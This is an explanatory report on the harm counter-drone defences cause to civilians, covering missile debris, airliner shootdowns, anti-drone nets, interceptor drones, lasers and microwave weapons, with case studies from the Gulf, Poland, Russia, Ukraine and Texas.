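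Even if there was a drone, the interception may have done more harm than it prevented. Lewis and colleagues call such a low interception irresponsible because the missile endangers residents as much as the drone does. In the break-even condition, d is then at least as large as h, so preventing harm to people can't justify firing. The government's reply assumes that the drone would have caused many deaths. The next day, an attack on Millennium Tower, a residential building in Bahrain, killed one woman and injured eight people, according to Human Rights Watch. But a drone that hits a small house full of sleeping people could kill a whole family, so the tower attack doesn't show what would have happened in Mahazza.

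The case also shows that the condition is incomplete, because it counts harm only from drones that the defence stops. A missile that misses can hurt people too, and crews often fire two at each target. Suppose one missile stops a drone 80% of the time, so that two stop it 96% of the time. With the Emirati values of h and d, the second missile prevents about 0.0017 deaths per drone. Firing it over a city is worthwhile only if second missiles kill fewer than about one person per 600 fired. That limit is hard to meet when a missile that misses can land with up to 84 kg of live warhead. A second shot is easier to justify against a ballistic missile, for which h is much higher.

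### Wyryki, Poland, September 2025

During the Russian drone incursion of 9–10 September 2025, a missile from a fighter jet hit the roof of a house in Wyryki-Wola, a village in eastern Poland. Officials at first attributed the damage to a drone, and the Polish press then reported that a missile from one of Poland's F-16s had hit the house. Prosecutors in Lublin eventually identified it as an AIM-9X Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile, fired by an F-35, according to hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). The warhead exploded after impact and damaged the house, neighbouring buildings and two cars, but injured nobody.

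The prosecutors closed the case without charges. They found that the pilots had fired on a direct order from the armed forces' operational commander, under procedures meant to protect civilians, and called the damage an "unavoidable collateral consequence". They did accept that the incident formally met the definition of an act endangering many people.

"Unavoidable" seems too strong. Most of the drones that fell in Poland that night were apparently unarmed decoys, so the missile probably did more damage on the ground than any of them. The pilots couldn't know which drones were armed, so it was reasonable to treat them all as dangerous. But they could in principle choose when to fire. A drone crossing eastern Poland spends much of its flight over fields and forest, where a missile that loses its target is far less likely to hit a house. Whether they had time to wait would depend on the drone's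 course and on how long they could track such a small heat source.

It also took two revisions to establish which aircraft had fired what, even though investigators had the missile's remains and the air force had records of every launch.

### Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer E190 was flying from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia while Ukrainian drones were attacking the region. A Russian Pantsir-S1, a vehicle that carries short-range missiles and guns, damaged the plane near Grozny, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* (2026). The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed while attempting an emergency landing near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

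Azerbaijan said from the start that something outside the aircraft had caused the crash, citing shrapnel holes in the fuselage and GPS jamming over Russia. Russia denied responsibility until 9 October 2025, when Vladimir Putin met Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, in Dushanbe.

Putin told Aliyev that Russian forces had been tracking three Ukrainian drones and that two missiles had exploded about 10 metres from the airliner, possibly because they self-destructed. He blamed technical failures in the air defence system, according to the Kremlin transcript in Meduza's *Putin admits Russian air defenses downed Azerbaijan Airlines flight last year* (2025). He also said that the damage probably came from missile debris rather than warhead fragments, which would explain why the captain thought he had hit a flock of birds. This distinction supports the claim that the missiles weren't homing on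 the airliner.

In a joint statement on 15 April 2026, the two governments attributed the crash to the unintentional activation of an air defence system. That is hard to reconcile with Putin's account, in which a crew was tracking drones and launched two missiles. More likely, the crew mistook the airliner for a drone, or the missiles followed the larger of two targets. Either way, a normal safety margin would have prevented the crash by keeping the airliner at least a few kilometres from a battery that was about to fire.

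The statement also announced a settlement. A Russian insurer had already paid the airline 1.003 billion roubles for the aircraft and 358.4 million roubles to survivors and families, about 5.3 million for each person on board. Azerbaijan had objected that these were insurance payments, not compensation from the Russian state. It had also demanded that Russia punish those responsible, but Russian investigators closed their criminal case, and the settlement did not include the demand. An anonymous expert told JAMnews that some of the soldiers involved were reportedly promoted.

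An earlier disaster had much the same cause. In January 2020, Iran left its airspace open after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq. Hours later, an Iranian crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

Kuwaiti air defences reportedly shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake in March 2026, during the Iranian attacks, even though Kuwait and the United States were defending the same airspace and fighters carry equipment that identifies them to friendly radar. Airliners have less protection because they identify themselves with civilian signals, which a missile crew may not be watching. Jamming used against drones may also make airliners harder to recognise, because it corrupts the positions they broadcast.

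Mistakes like these are rare, but they can do more harm overall than debris. If one interception in 50,000 destroyed an airliner with 150 people on board, it would add an average of 0.003 deaths per interception, the same rate as debris caused in the Emirates. A defender can't see this risk in its own record until an accident happens.

### Reducing the harm

Shooting drones down further from the city is the most effective way to reduce harm from debris, where the geography allows it. A radar on a mast can detect a low-flying drone from about 64 km away, and a Shahed takes 21 minutes to cover that distance. On the Gulf coast, the defender can use that time to fire while the drone is over water, but debris from interceptions has still damaged ships off Fujairah.

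An inland city needs many more batteries to do the same. A battery with a reach of 15 km covers about 30 km of a ring around the city, so a ring 20 km from the centre takes five batteries and one 50 km out takes eleven. Moving batteries further out also tends to thin the last line of defence. A cheaper option is to hold fire for a few seconds when a drone is about to leave a built-up area, since a Shahed crosses 500 metres in ten seconds. This works only if the crew will still have a shot afterwards.

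Defenders can also let some weapons through. A ballistic missile follows a predictable path, so radar can show early whether it will land in the desert. In the Emirates, 13 of the first 186 ballistic missiles fell into the sea without endangering anyone on land, according to *Factbox-Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries* (Mills, 2026). A drone can turn at any moment, so predicting where it will land is much less reliable.

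When a crew lets weapons through, it also matters whom the crew is protecting. ACLED reports that as interceptor stocks fell, the United States allowed some projectiles to pass when they did not threaten American forces. This policy saved missiles and avoided debris if the projectiles were heading for empty ground, but it moved the harm from one group to another if they were heading for a Kuwaiti power station.

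A minimum altitude for missiles would have prevented the injuries in Mahazza. By a standard blast formula, 50 kg of explosive produces a pressure wave of about 3.6 kilopascals at 100 metres, enough to break many windows, and about 0.6 at 500 metres, which breaks few. But many attack drones fly below 100 metres for much of their route, and a strict minimum would protect them from missiles. A better rule would apply only to large missiles over housing, and leave low drones to weapons with little or no explosive. It should also limit the angle of fire, since a missile launched almost level stays close to rooftops for its whole flight. Crews could break the rule to stop a drone about to hit a crowded place.

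Warnings and shelter cost little and protect people from debris of any source. Human Rights Watch's *Gulf countries conflict hardships leave migrants in limbo* (2026) reports that migrant workers in the Gulf credited the warning systems with protecting them. The Emirates kept its system running after the worst of the attacks. The National's *UAE air defence systems respond to missile threat* (2026) reports that residents of Dubai and Sharjah received a phone alert on 18 August and an all-clear shortly afterwards. Quick all-clears help because people are more likely to obey an alert that lasts ten minutes than one that lasts all night.

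But a warning protects only people who can act on it. At least six of the eight people probably killed by debris in the Emirates were in vehicles, on a road or working outdoors. A delivery worker in Qatar told Human Rights Watch that there was no way to know where the next missile would land, and added, "But I go anyway." Employers could stop outdoor work during alerts without docking pay, and cities could mark underpasses and car parks where drivers can wait. Shelters also have to be open. In June 2023, wreckage from an intercepted missile killed three people, including a nine-year-old girl and her mother, beside a Kyiv clinic whose shelter they had been unable to enter.

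Only closing the airspace before the first shot protects passengers already in the air, because warnings can't help them. An airliner near the end of its descent may need 20 minutes to land or fly clear, about as long as a Shahed takes to arrive after coastal radar first detects it. Waiting for radar detection therefore leaves almost no margin, and intelligence about a launch hundreds of kilometres away is a much better trigger for closing the airspace. The missile crew should also have to get confirmation from air traffic control that the area is empty before firing.

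Closing airspace early disrupts flights, as now happens almost daily in Russia. But a government that has put missile batteries near an airport and authorised their crews to fire has no good reason to keep flights running during an attack.

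## Nets and interceptor drones

Defenders can avoid firing missiles over people by catching a drone in a net or hitting it with another drone. Nets work well against small, slow quadcopters, and adding a parachute cuts the energy of the fall to about a tenth. Interceptor drones can stop much larger targets, and Ukraine was receiving nearly 950 of them a day in December 2025, according to Odessa Journal. But when an interceptor hits a Shahed over a city, people below may be only slightly safer than if a missile had hit it, because most of the danger comes from the Shahed's own warhead.

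### Catching a drone in flight

A net gun fires a folded net with weights at its corners, which spread it out in flight. The reported ranges of 90 to 300 metres are probably optimistic for a moving target. If the net flies at 30 metres per second, it takes three seconds to cover 90 metres. A drone that starts accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared as the shooter fires would by then be 22 metres from the expected spot. At a range of 15 metres, the net arrives in half a second and the drone has moved only about 60 cm, which a net 3 metres across could still cover. The speeds and sizes in this example are invented, and there seems to be no public trial that measured hit rates at different speeds, but the example illustrates why net guns suit drones that hover close by.

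A drone can carry the net much closer to its target. The best-known model is the DroneHunter F700, a six-rotor aircraft from the American company Fortem. It finds the target with its own radar and cameras, fires a net on a tether and tows the captured drone to a drop-off point. If the target is too heavy to tow, the DroneHunter fires a net attached to a parachute. The German company Diehl offers its Cicada interceptor with either a net or a warhead, according to ESD.

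The US Department of Homeland Security ordered Fortem's equipment to protect stadiums at the 2026 football World Cup. Norsk Luftvern overstates the safety of Fortem's DroneHunter by crediting it with "zero collateral damage", since the net can miss, the tether can break, and the interceptor can fall on someone. No agency seems to have published how many drones the DroneHunter caught or missed at the tournament, or whether anyone was hurt. Police forces also own net launchers, but there are few public figures on how often they use them.

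### The fall of a one-kilogram quadcopter

The formula for the energy of falling debris, E = m²·g / (ρ·C·A), also applies to a captured drone. The table assumes that a falling 1 kg quadcopter has a frontal area A of 0.04 square metres and a drag coefficient C of 1.

| How it comes down | Landing speed | Energy on landing |
|---|---|---|
| Falls freely, rotors stopped | 20 m/s | 204 joules |
| Under a parachute 1 metre wide | 4.6 m/s | 10 joules |
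| Under the same parachute, with 0.5 kg of net and fittings attached | 5.6 m/s | 23 joules |

Under American rules on flying small drones over people, a falling drone may cause no more injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) to a person, or 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) under tighter operating conditions. European rules for one class of light drone allow up to 80 joules to the head, almost the same as NATO's 79-joule threshold for hazardous fragments. A plastic drone bends and tumbles on impact, so it transfers only part of its energy. Even so, the freely falling quadcopter would have to transfer less than a thirteenth of its energy to meet the stricter American limit.

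With the net attached, the 1-metre parachute misses that limit too, because the energy grows with the square of the weight. A parachute 1.25 metres wide would meet it. The parachute also needs time to open, and a drone that stops flying at 20 metres hits the ground in about two seconds. A fall of 100 metres under the 1-metre parachute takes about 22 seconds, and a wind of 10 metres per second would carry the drone about 220 metres in that time, perhaps over a road or a runway.

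A net without a parachute or tether barely protects people below, because the drone falls almost as it would after a collision. But the drone comes down in one piece, and a net that misses does little damage.

Nets and parachutes don't work for heavy drones. A 200 kg Shahed would need a parachute about 72 metres wide to land with 80 joules of kinetic energy, and its warhead would still be live. Catching it would also be hard, because a net has to absorb about 250,000 joules to stop a Shahed, compared with about 330 for a Mavic at full speed.

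### Nets over Ukraine's roads

Ukrainian crews hang mesh over and beside roads so that small attack drones hit the cords instead of vehicles. Unlike jamming, the mesh also works against drones controlled through optical fibres. The military transport service began installing it to keep ammunition and food moving along threatened roads, according to ArmyInform's *Trucks were simply burning on the road* (2026). Many of the nets are old fishing nets. One Swedish group and its partners have delivered about 500 tons of them from the Nordic countries, as Bowles describes in *Anti-Drone Nets*.

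Ukraine's road-netting programme is large but behind schedule. In February 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, planned to cover another 4,000 km of road by the end of the year. By mid-November crews had covered just over 2,200 km since April 2025, according to UNN's *На прифронтових дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026). A national strategy now makes protecting routes a priority until 2028 (Mukhina, *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*, 2026).

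It is harder to establish how many lives the nets save. Oleksandr Prokudin, the governor of Kherson region, told the local outlet MOST in January 2026 that no drone had yet flown through the net tunnels. Some Molniya drones, which are small aeroplanes, had pierced the nets but fallen on the road short of their targets. Prokudin is responsible for the nets, so he has reason to praise them. Bowles, who has travelled on the netted roads, points out that a drone can enter through an open end or a hole and sit by the roadside until a vehicle comes. Nick Connolly, a reporter for the German broadcaster DW, found that nets often deflect or slow small FPV drones but can't stop heavy ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of attacks on similar roads with and without nets, which would show how well they work.

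In the break-even condition, the harm from a fixed net belongs almost entirely to F, because the net is there whether or not drones come. Weather accounts for much of the recorded harm:

- In late January 2026 a sharp drop in temperature damaged the poles on the main road from Kherson to Mykolaiv, and the authorities restricted traffic, according to UNN's *Traffic on one of the routes to Kherson is restricted*.
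- Around the same time, ice up to 2.3 cm thick made nets and metal struts sag in Kharkiv region, and the road service took some of them down, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The restoration service explained the dismantling of ADZ on the roads*.
- In April wind damaged nets in the suburbs of Kherson, as Ukrainian News reports in *Wind damages anti-drone structures in Kherson Region*.

Repairs made up nearly a third of the length of netting that crews completed in February 2026. They built 125 km of new nets and restored 55 km of old ones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine ramps up road protection from Russian drone attacks, defense minister says* (2026).

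Nets also make driving harder. At night, headlights reflect off the mesh and can dazzle drivers. People who live along a netted road need gaps to reach their houses, and drones can get in through those gaps. A fire engine or ambulance can't turn off the road wherever it needs to. No agency appears to have counted delays to emergency vehicles, and the nets may well save their crews more often than they delay them, because Russian forces also target rescue workers with drones.

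Nets also trap animals. Iryna Snopko, who runs a bird shelter near Kyiv, told AFP that birds "very often" get caught in anti-drone nets and injure their wings, according to The Standard's *Wiped out*. Discarded optical fibre entangles birds too, so the share of injuries caused by nets can't be worked out from the shelter's intake. In May, border guards freed a roe deer from a net, according to UNITED24 Media's *Roe Deer Trapped in Anti-Drone Net Rescued by Ukrainian Border Guards*. There is no estimate of how many animals die. Nets would be worth having on a road that FPV drones attack every day even if they killed many animals, but the case for them would be much weaker along a long stretch of European border where drones rarely come.

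### How interceptor drones work

Radar or another sensor gives the crew of an interceptor drone the target's rough position. A pilot or onboard software then uses the interceptor's camera for the last part of the chase. Ukrainian models used against Shaheds commonly carry a small charge, while the American Anvil and the Bumblebee V2 only ram.

An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry put the average price of an interceptor drone at up to $3,000, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026). Just Security puts one popular model, the Sting, at about $2,500, compared with more than $3 million for a Patriot missile. More than 150 Ukrainian companies make interceptors, according to an interviewee in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*. The army received twice as many interceptors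 in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026).

Interceptor drones' share of kills is less certain. In February 2026 Yuriy Cherevashenko, a deputy commander in the Ukrainian Air Force, put it at 30% of all airborne targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* (2026). TWZ's interviewee said interceptors destroy most Shaheds. Both could be right, since the first figure covers every type of target. Other counts are harder to reconcile. Ukrainska Pravda gives more than 3,000 kills by late April for one model, the P1-Sun, while *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) gives just over 3,500 by May for all Ukrainian interceptors. Several other models were in heavy use, so at least one of these counts is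 probably wrong or uses a different definition.

President Volodymyr Zelensky put the average success rate of interceptor drones at 68%. If attempts were independent, two interceptors would stop 90% of targets and three would stop 97%. Three cost around $9,000 in total, still far less than a Shahed, so crews can afford to miss.

### What becomes of the interceptors that miss

An interceptor that misses can turn and try again while its battery lasts. If it still misses, the crew may be able to land it, as Latvian forces did in November 2026, or it may destroy itself or fall with its explosive charge still on board. Nobody seems to have published how often each happens.

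Many interceptor drones must miss their targets. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), defenders destroyed 7,143 Shahed-type drones and decoys in October. If interceptor drones destroyed 30% of those and succeeded 68% of the time, about 3,150 flew and about 1,000 missed.

An interceptor drone that misses is much less dangerous than a missile that misses, because the simpler drones weigh a few kilograms and a PAC-2 missile weighs about 900 kg. The distance at which a blast causes a given level of damage grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight. A half-kilogram charge, an assumed but realistic size, would therefore damage about a twentieth of the area that the PAC-2's 50 kg of explosive would. It could still kill someone standing next to it.

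There seems to be no count of civilians hurt by interceptor drones. The lack of a count isn't strong evidence of safety, because Ukrainian officials usually attribute such injuries to "debris" without naming the weapon. UNITED24 Media notes in *How Ukraine started 2026 with record anti-Shahed drone production* that Ukraine also rarely separates drones downed by interceptors from those downed by guns, missiles or jamming. A researcher would therefore lack both the injury count and the interception count needed to calculate an injury rate.

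### When they hit a Shahed

Using an interceptor drone instead of a missile makes less difference when the interception succeeds. The earlier estimate for a missile hitting a Shahed over a city was a lethal area of 323 square metres, of which the Shahed's own warhead accounted for 252. Using a drone eliminates the missile's steel fragments and perhaps half the heavy pieces, which reduces the total by 17%, to 267 square metres.

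Even that gain depends on the assumption that the warhead has a 20% chance of exploding on the ground. A ramming drone or a small charge may be less likely than a Patriot to set it off in the air. If the chance of an explosion on the ground rose to just over 24%, the gain would disappear. There is no public data on how often either weapon detonates a Shahed's warhead.

Where the interception happens probably matters more. Crews with interceptor drones are cheap enough to post in large numbers along the attacking drones' route, so they can intercept them over farmland. Ukraine uses some interceptors this way and keeps simpler ones for the last kilometre before a substation or an apartment block, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). An interception in that last kilometre brings the wreck down close to the people being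 protected.

### Speed and numbers

An interceptor that flies at 300 km/h catches a Shahed from 5 km behind in two and a half minutes. It cannot catch a jet-powered one flying at 400 km/h from behind, so the crew has to be ahead of the target and meet it almost head-on. The two then close at about 194 metres per second, and a pilot who first sees the target at 500 metres has about two and a half seconds to steer into it. The reaction time of crews who shoot at drones from trucks can likewise fall from about a minute to six seconds, according to Katola (2026) in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*.

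Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, and the share of all drones that Ukraine stopped then fell. In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet drones and stopped 91% of the others (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). About 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others got through. These percentages cover every kind of defence, so the rate for interceptor drones alone could be quite different. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting, has built a faster version, the Sting S, to counter jet drones, and it was moving towards mass production in September.

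A net-carrying drone has little chance against anything that fast, and it is also poorly suited to stopping several drones at once. If it tows each catch to a drop-off point a kilometre away at 10 metres per second, the round trip takes more than three minutes, in which another Mavic can fly 5 km. ESD describes a Fortem test of simultaneous captures that used five DroneHunters against five targets. A defender would therefore need about as many hunters as the largest number of drones likely to arrive together.

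### Which to use where

At a stadium or an airport in peacetime, a net-carrying drone is usually the best way to remove a small drone by force, as long as flights have stopped and the route to the drop-off point avoids the crowd. If the small drone is hovering over people and doesn't seem dangerous, it may be safer to find the pilot, because a failed capture could drop the drone on the people below with 200 joules of energy.

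Fixed nets are the better choice for a road, a substation or a hospital entrance that small attack drones keep hitting. Against propeller-driven Shaheds, interceptor drones should replace missiles wherever crews can reach the target outside built-up areas, because they are cheap and a miss does little damage. Missiles still make sense against cruise and ballistic missiles, and against jet drones that the interceptors can't reach in time. Some weapons, such as the American Coyote Block 2+, fall between interceptor drones and missiles. The Coyote carries a warhead, has a range of about 15 km and flies at up to 595 km/h, fast enough for current jet drones.

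## Lasers and high-power microwaves

Lasers and microwave weapons fire no projectiles, so unlike interceptor drones, they drop no debris on people below when they miss. But their energy travels past the target and can reach pilots' eyes or other people's electronics. So far the best-documented harm has come from poor coordination. In February 2026, American border agents fired an Army laser near El Paso, Texas, without telling the FAA, which then shut the city's airspace for several hours.

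### How a laser brings a drone down

A laser weapon works by heating its target. *State of the Art and Evolution of High Energy Laser Weapons* likens the effect to a blowtorch. The light arrives almost instantly, but the heating can take tens of seconds, and the crew must keep the beam on the same few centimetres of a moving drone throughout. Rain and moisture weaken the beam (Ryan 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*).

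A laser stops drones one at a time. At ten seconds each, stopping 49 drones would take more than eight minutes, long enough for a Mavic at full speed to fly 12 km.

A drone that fails in the air falls freely, so a 1 kg quadcopter lands with about 200 joules of energy. Lasers and microwaves leave no unexploded ordnance of their own on the ground (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*), but the drone's warhead can still land live.

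### Where the rest of the light goes

Some of the laser light misses the drone, especially when the beam wanders or the drone falls out of it. AeroVironment, which makes the LOCUST laser that the Army uses on the Mexican border, argues in *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026) that this light soon becomes harmless. The company says the beam narrows to a focus at the target and then spreads, losing about nine-tenths of its intensity within a few hundred metres.

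An example with partly invented numbers suggests that this is right about damage to aircraft but not about eyes. The Army's version of LOCUST has a power of 20 kilowatts, according to SOFX's *FAA and Pentagon Greenlight AMP-HEL Laser on Southern Border*. Suppose its telescope is 30 cm wide and focuses the beam to a 3 cm spot on a drone 1.5 km away, where the light is about 28,000 times as intense as sunlight. Beyond the focus, the beam widens by 20 cm per kilometre. After 450 metres its intensity has fallen tenfold, as AeroVironment says. After 10 km the beam is 2 metres wide and only about six times as intense as sunlight, too weak to harm an airliner's structure in passing.

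The human eye is far more sensitive because it focuses the light onto a tiny spot on the retina. International guidelines limit exposure at this wavelength to about 50 watts per square metre for ten seconds or more. The beam in the example stays above that limit for more than 100 km past the drone, ignoring losses in the air. At 10 km past the drone, an airliner flying at 250 metres per second would cross the beam in 8 milliseconds, and the light would still be about twenty times the limit for an exposure that short.

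The limits include a safety margin, the aircraft's nose shields the crew from light coming from steeply below, and the windscreen blocks some infrared, so an injury is possible but not likely. However, the beam is invisible, so a pilot would not know to look away.

Light also reflects off the drone. These reflections are hard to predict because the surface changes as it heats up and melts (Eckel, 2019, *Laser weapon activities in Germany*). Henrichsen, Schwarz and colleagues (2021), in *Laser safety assessments supported by analyses of reflections from metallic targets*, measured reflections from four metal samples and found that most of the reflected light scattered, so it endangered eyes over a much shorter distance than the direct beam, even under worst-case assumptions. Azarian, Beyazit and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental investigation of high-energy laser reflections from melting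 metallic targets*, put that distance at 560 metres for a 100-kilowatt laser reflecting off melting steel. If the intensity falls with the square of the distance, it would be about 250 metres for a 20-kilowatt laser. The danger is mostly to people close to a low-flying drone. Many small drones are plastic, for which the distance could be quite different.

Air scatters some of the laser's light too. According to Eckel, this is almost harmless in clear air. The hazard grows in fog, but fog also makes the weapon less useful.

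A beam aimed upwards can also reach satellites. At an altitude of 500 km, the beam in the example would be 100 metres wide and less than 1/500 as intense as sunlight, so it could not heat a satellite noticeably. A satellite's camera is more vulnerable if it points straight at the laser, because its lens concentrates the light. INSS's *Laser Focusing Defense Capabilities* describes how lasers can dazzle or permanently damage such sensors.

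The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3100.11* (2016) requires US forces to manage the risk of accidentally hitting satellites with lasers. Satellite orbits are predictable, so the military's Laser Clearinghouse helps operators avoid firing when a satellite is in the way, a method that DEPS's *Laser Deconfliction* (2025) calls predictive avoidance. This is easy on a test range but harder for a crew defending a base, because the drone's position determines where the laser points.

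### El Paso, 10–11 February 2026

US Customs and Border Protection borrowed a laser from the Pentagon and fired it near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, in the second week of February. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to meet later that month to discuss the laser's use, according to The Texas Tribune.

Late on 10 February the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, and said the closure would last ten days. It reopened the airspace the next morning, after more than seven hours by Ryan's account. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and air ambulances had to divert to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 70 km away. The city's mayor and its representative in Congress, Veronica Escobar, said they had received no notice.

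Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the FAA and the military had dealt with an incursion by a Mexican cartel's drone. Escobar said this was not what Congress had been told. Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that a US official then told NPR that the agents had apparently shot down a metallised party balloon. OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), an AP story, reports that the laser hit no target. Both accounts contradict Duffy's, and the balloon account is more plausible because DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) also reports it.

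Shooting down a balloon has no benefit in the break-even condition, so the closure was pure loss. The FAA's decision to close the airspace was still reasonable at first, since it could not know when or in which direction CBP would fire again. Announcing a ten-day closure is harder to defend, because it sent travellers looking for other airports, and a short closure, renewed if necessary, would have protected aircraft just as well.

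### Fort Hancock, 26 February 2026

Sixteen days later, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 80 km south-east of El Paso. They thought it was a threat, but it belonged to CBP. A preliminary internal report found that CBP had not told the military it was flying a drone there, according to Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. The FAA closed airspace again, but the area was smaller and the closure did not affect commercial flights.

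The military must formally notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone in American airspace (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests*). That rule would not have saved CBP's drone, because the soldiers needed to know which drones other US agencies were flying. A shared list of planned flights would have given them that information. In March, Senator Duckworth's office (2026) published a letter asking the inspectors general of three departments to investigate how the agencies had coordinated before both events.

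### What the White Sands tests covered

The Pentagon and the FAA tested the Army's laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. They wanted to measure the laser's effect on aircraft material, check its automatic shut-off and inform analyses of eye safety for aircrew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Task Force, FAA to Test Counter-Drone Laser*.

Testers fired a laser at the fuselage of a grounded Boeing 767 from various distances. A spokesperson for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Army-led body that coordinates American counter-drone work, told DefenseScoop that exposures of up to eight seconds at the laser's maximum effective range caused no structural damage. An airliner in flight would cross the beam in only a fraction of a second. But the beam is weakest at maximum range, and the spokesperson gave no results for shorter ranges.

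On the second day, aircraft flew behind simulated drones to test the laser's automatic shut-off. The laser detects the position signals that airliners broadcast and stops firing if an aircraft is close to the line of fire. It had also shut itself off unexpectedly during the tests while tracking a target. The testers eventually worked out that an airliner approaching distant Albuquerque had come within about one degree of the laser's aim.

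That margin is wide compared with the beam in the earlier example, which spreads by only about a hundredth of a degree. It would also rarely prevent a crew from firing. If 50 aircraft were spread evenly over the lowest ten degrees of the sky, the chance that one was within a degree of the drone at any moment would be about 4%.

The shut-off can miss light and military aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Those that do usually get it from satellite navigation, so a defender who jams or spoofs GPS while firing a laser may weaken the laser's safeguard. AeroVironment says its lasers also check keep-out zones and radar data from a wider command system, which should protect some of these aircraft.

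### The agreement of 10 April

The FAA and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement five weeks after the tests. Their joint statement, published by the FAA (2026), concludes that the laser does not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, made the stronger claim that such systems "do not present an increased risk to the flying public", which rules out even the small increase in risk that the joint statement's wording could allow.

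The agencies released no data to support either. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026), the task force declined to provide the agreement and the FAA did not immediately respond to a request for it. DefenseScoop had also been unable to determine whether the tests covered all of an aircraft's systems. Neither agency has published a distance at which the beam is safe for a pilot's eyes, although eye safety was one of the stated aims.

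The best public evidence of safety is AeroVironment's statement that its LOCUST team engaged more than a thousand drones in four years of tests without an incident. With 95% confidence, the chance of an incident is therefore below about 0.3% per engagement. This is encouraging but far from the aviation standard of one in a billion, and most of the tests presumably took place in controlled airspace. Because the case for the laser's safety rests mainly on its physics and its shut-off, the missing measurements matter.

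### Use since August

The laser entered border operations on 24 August, according to US Northern Command, cited in WBAP's *Lasers, Not Missiles* (2026). It destroyed 11 drones in ten days. Military officials told CBS that suspected drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley had fallen by about 75%, but acknowledged that operators might have changed their routes.

Eleven drones cannot account for that drop directly. The Department of Homeland Security detected more than 27,000 drones near the whole southern border in the last half of 2024, or about 150 a day. If the laser caused the drop, it did so mostly by scaring operators off. That would be a benefit, since it lowers N, but only if the drones don't cross somewhere else, and ten days is too short to tell whether they do.

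The US military plans to use more lasers. In September, the Army awarded AeroVironment a $464.8 million contract to produce laser weapons (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*). Later that month, the Space Force was planning to use lasers at its Cape Canaveral launch site, according to *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport* (Altman, 2026).

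By early November a LOCUST was guarding Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida estate (Trevithick, 2026, *Laser Weapon Now Guarding Trump’s Mar-a-Lago Estate*). The estate is a few kilometres from Palm Beach International Airport, so pilots there have more reason to want the eye-safety results than pilots along most of the border.

*Site Selections Announced for Directed-Energy Counter-Drone Program* (Scher) lists the five bases the Pentagon chose in May for a trial of lasers and microwave weapons. In August the task force's director, Matt Ross, gave reporters a different list of four. On 5 October the Pentagon named three lasers and one microwave weapon for the year-long trial, but did not announce which weapon would go to which base.

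### How a microwave weapon stops many drones at once

A microwave weapon reaches a drone's circuits through its wiring, which acts as a set of antennas. The beam induces voltages in the wires that can destroy the chips connected to them.

*A Multi-Physics Simulation Framework for High-Power Microwave Counter-Unmanned Aerial System Design* (Jafari and Anbarjafari, 2026) models a 25-kilowatt transmitter with a 60 cm dish, operating at 2.45 GHz, the frequency of microwave ovens and some Wi-Fi. Wires about 6 cm long, half the wavelength, pick up the most energy. A field of 300 volts per metre induces about 45 volts in such a wire, more than the 20 to 40 volts that destroy a typical transistor in a motor controller.

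The microwave beam is a cone about 14 degrees wide, so at 30 metres it covers a circle 7.5 metres across. Every drone inside it receives the energy at once. The aim can be a few degrees off, whereas a laser has to be accurate to a tiny fraction of a degree.

The simulated weapon has a short range. Jafari and Anbarjafari ran 10,000 trials with random variations in aim, wiring and the angle of the drone, and the weapon disabled 51% of drones at 20 metres and 13% at 40 metres. In simulations without those variations, concentrating the power in 500-kilowatt pulses raised the distance at which the weapon disables 90% of drones from about 18 to 88 metres.

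The model counts a drone as downed once it loses its satellite receiver, which is doubtful. The receiver is the most fragile part, so a weak pulse may destroy it and leave the motors running. The drone could then fly on, unable to determine its position.

### The 49-drone test

The American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas weapon at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on 26 August 2025. According to Epirus, Leonidas brought down all 61 drones flown that day, including a swarm of 49 at once. Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) describes waves of drones tumbling out of the sky. Axios was the only news outlet present.

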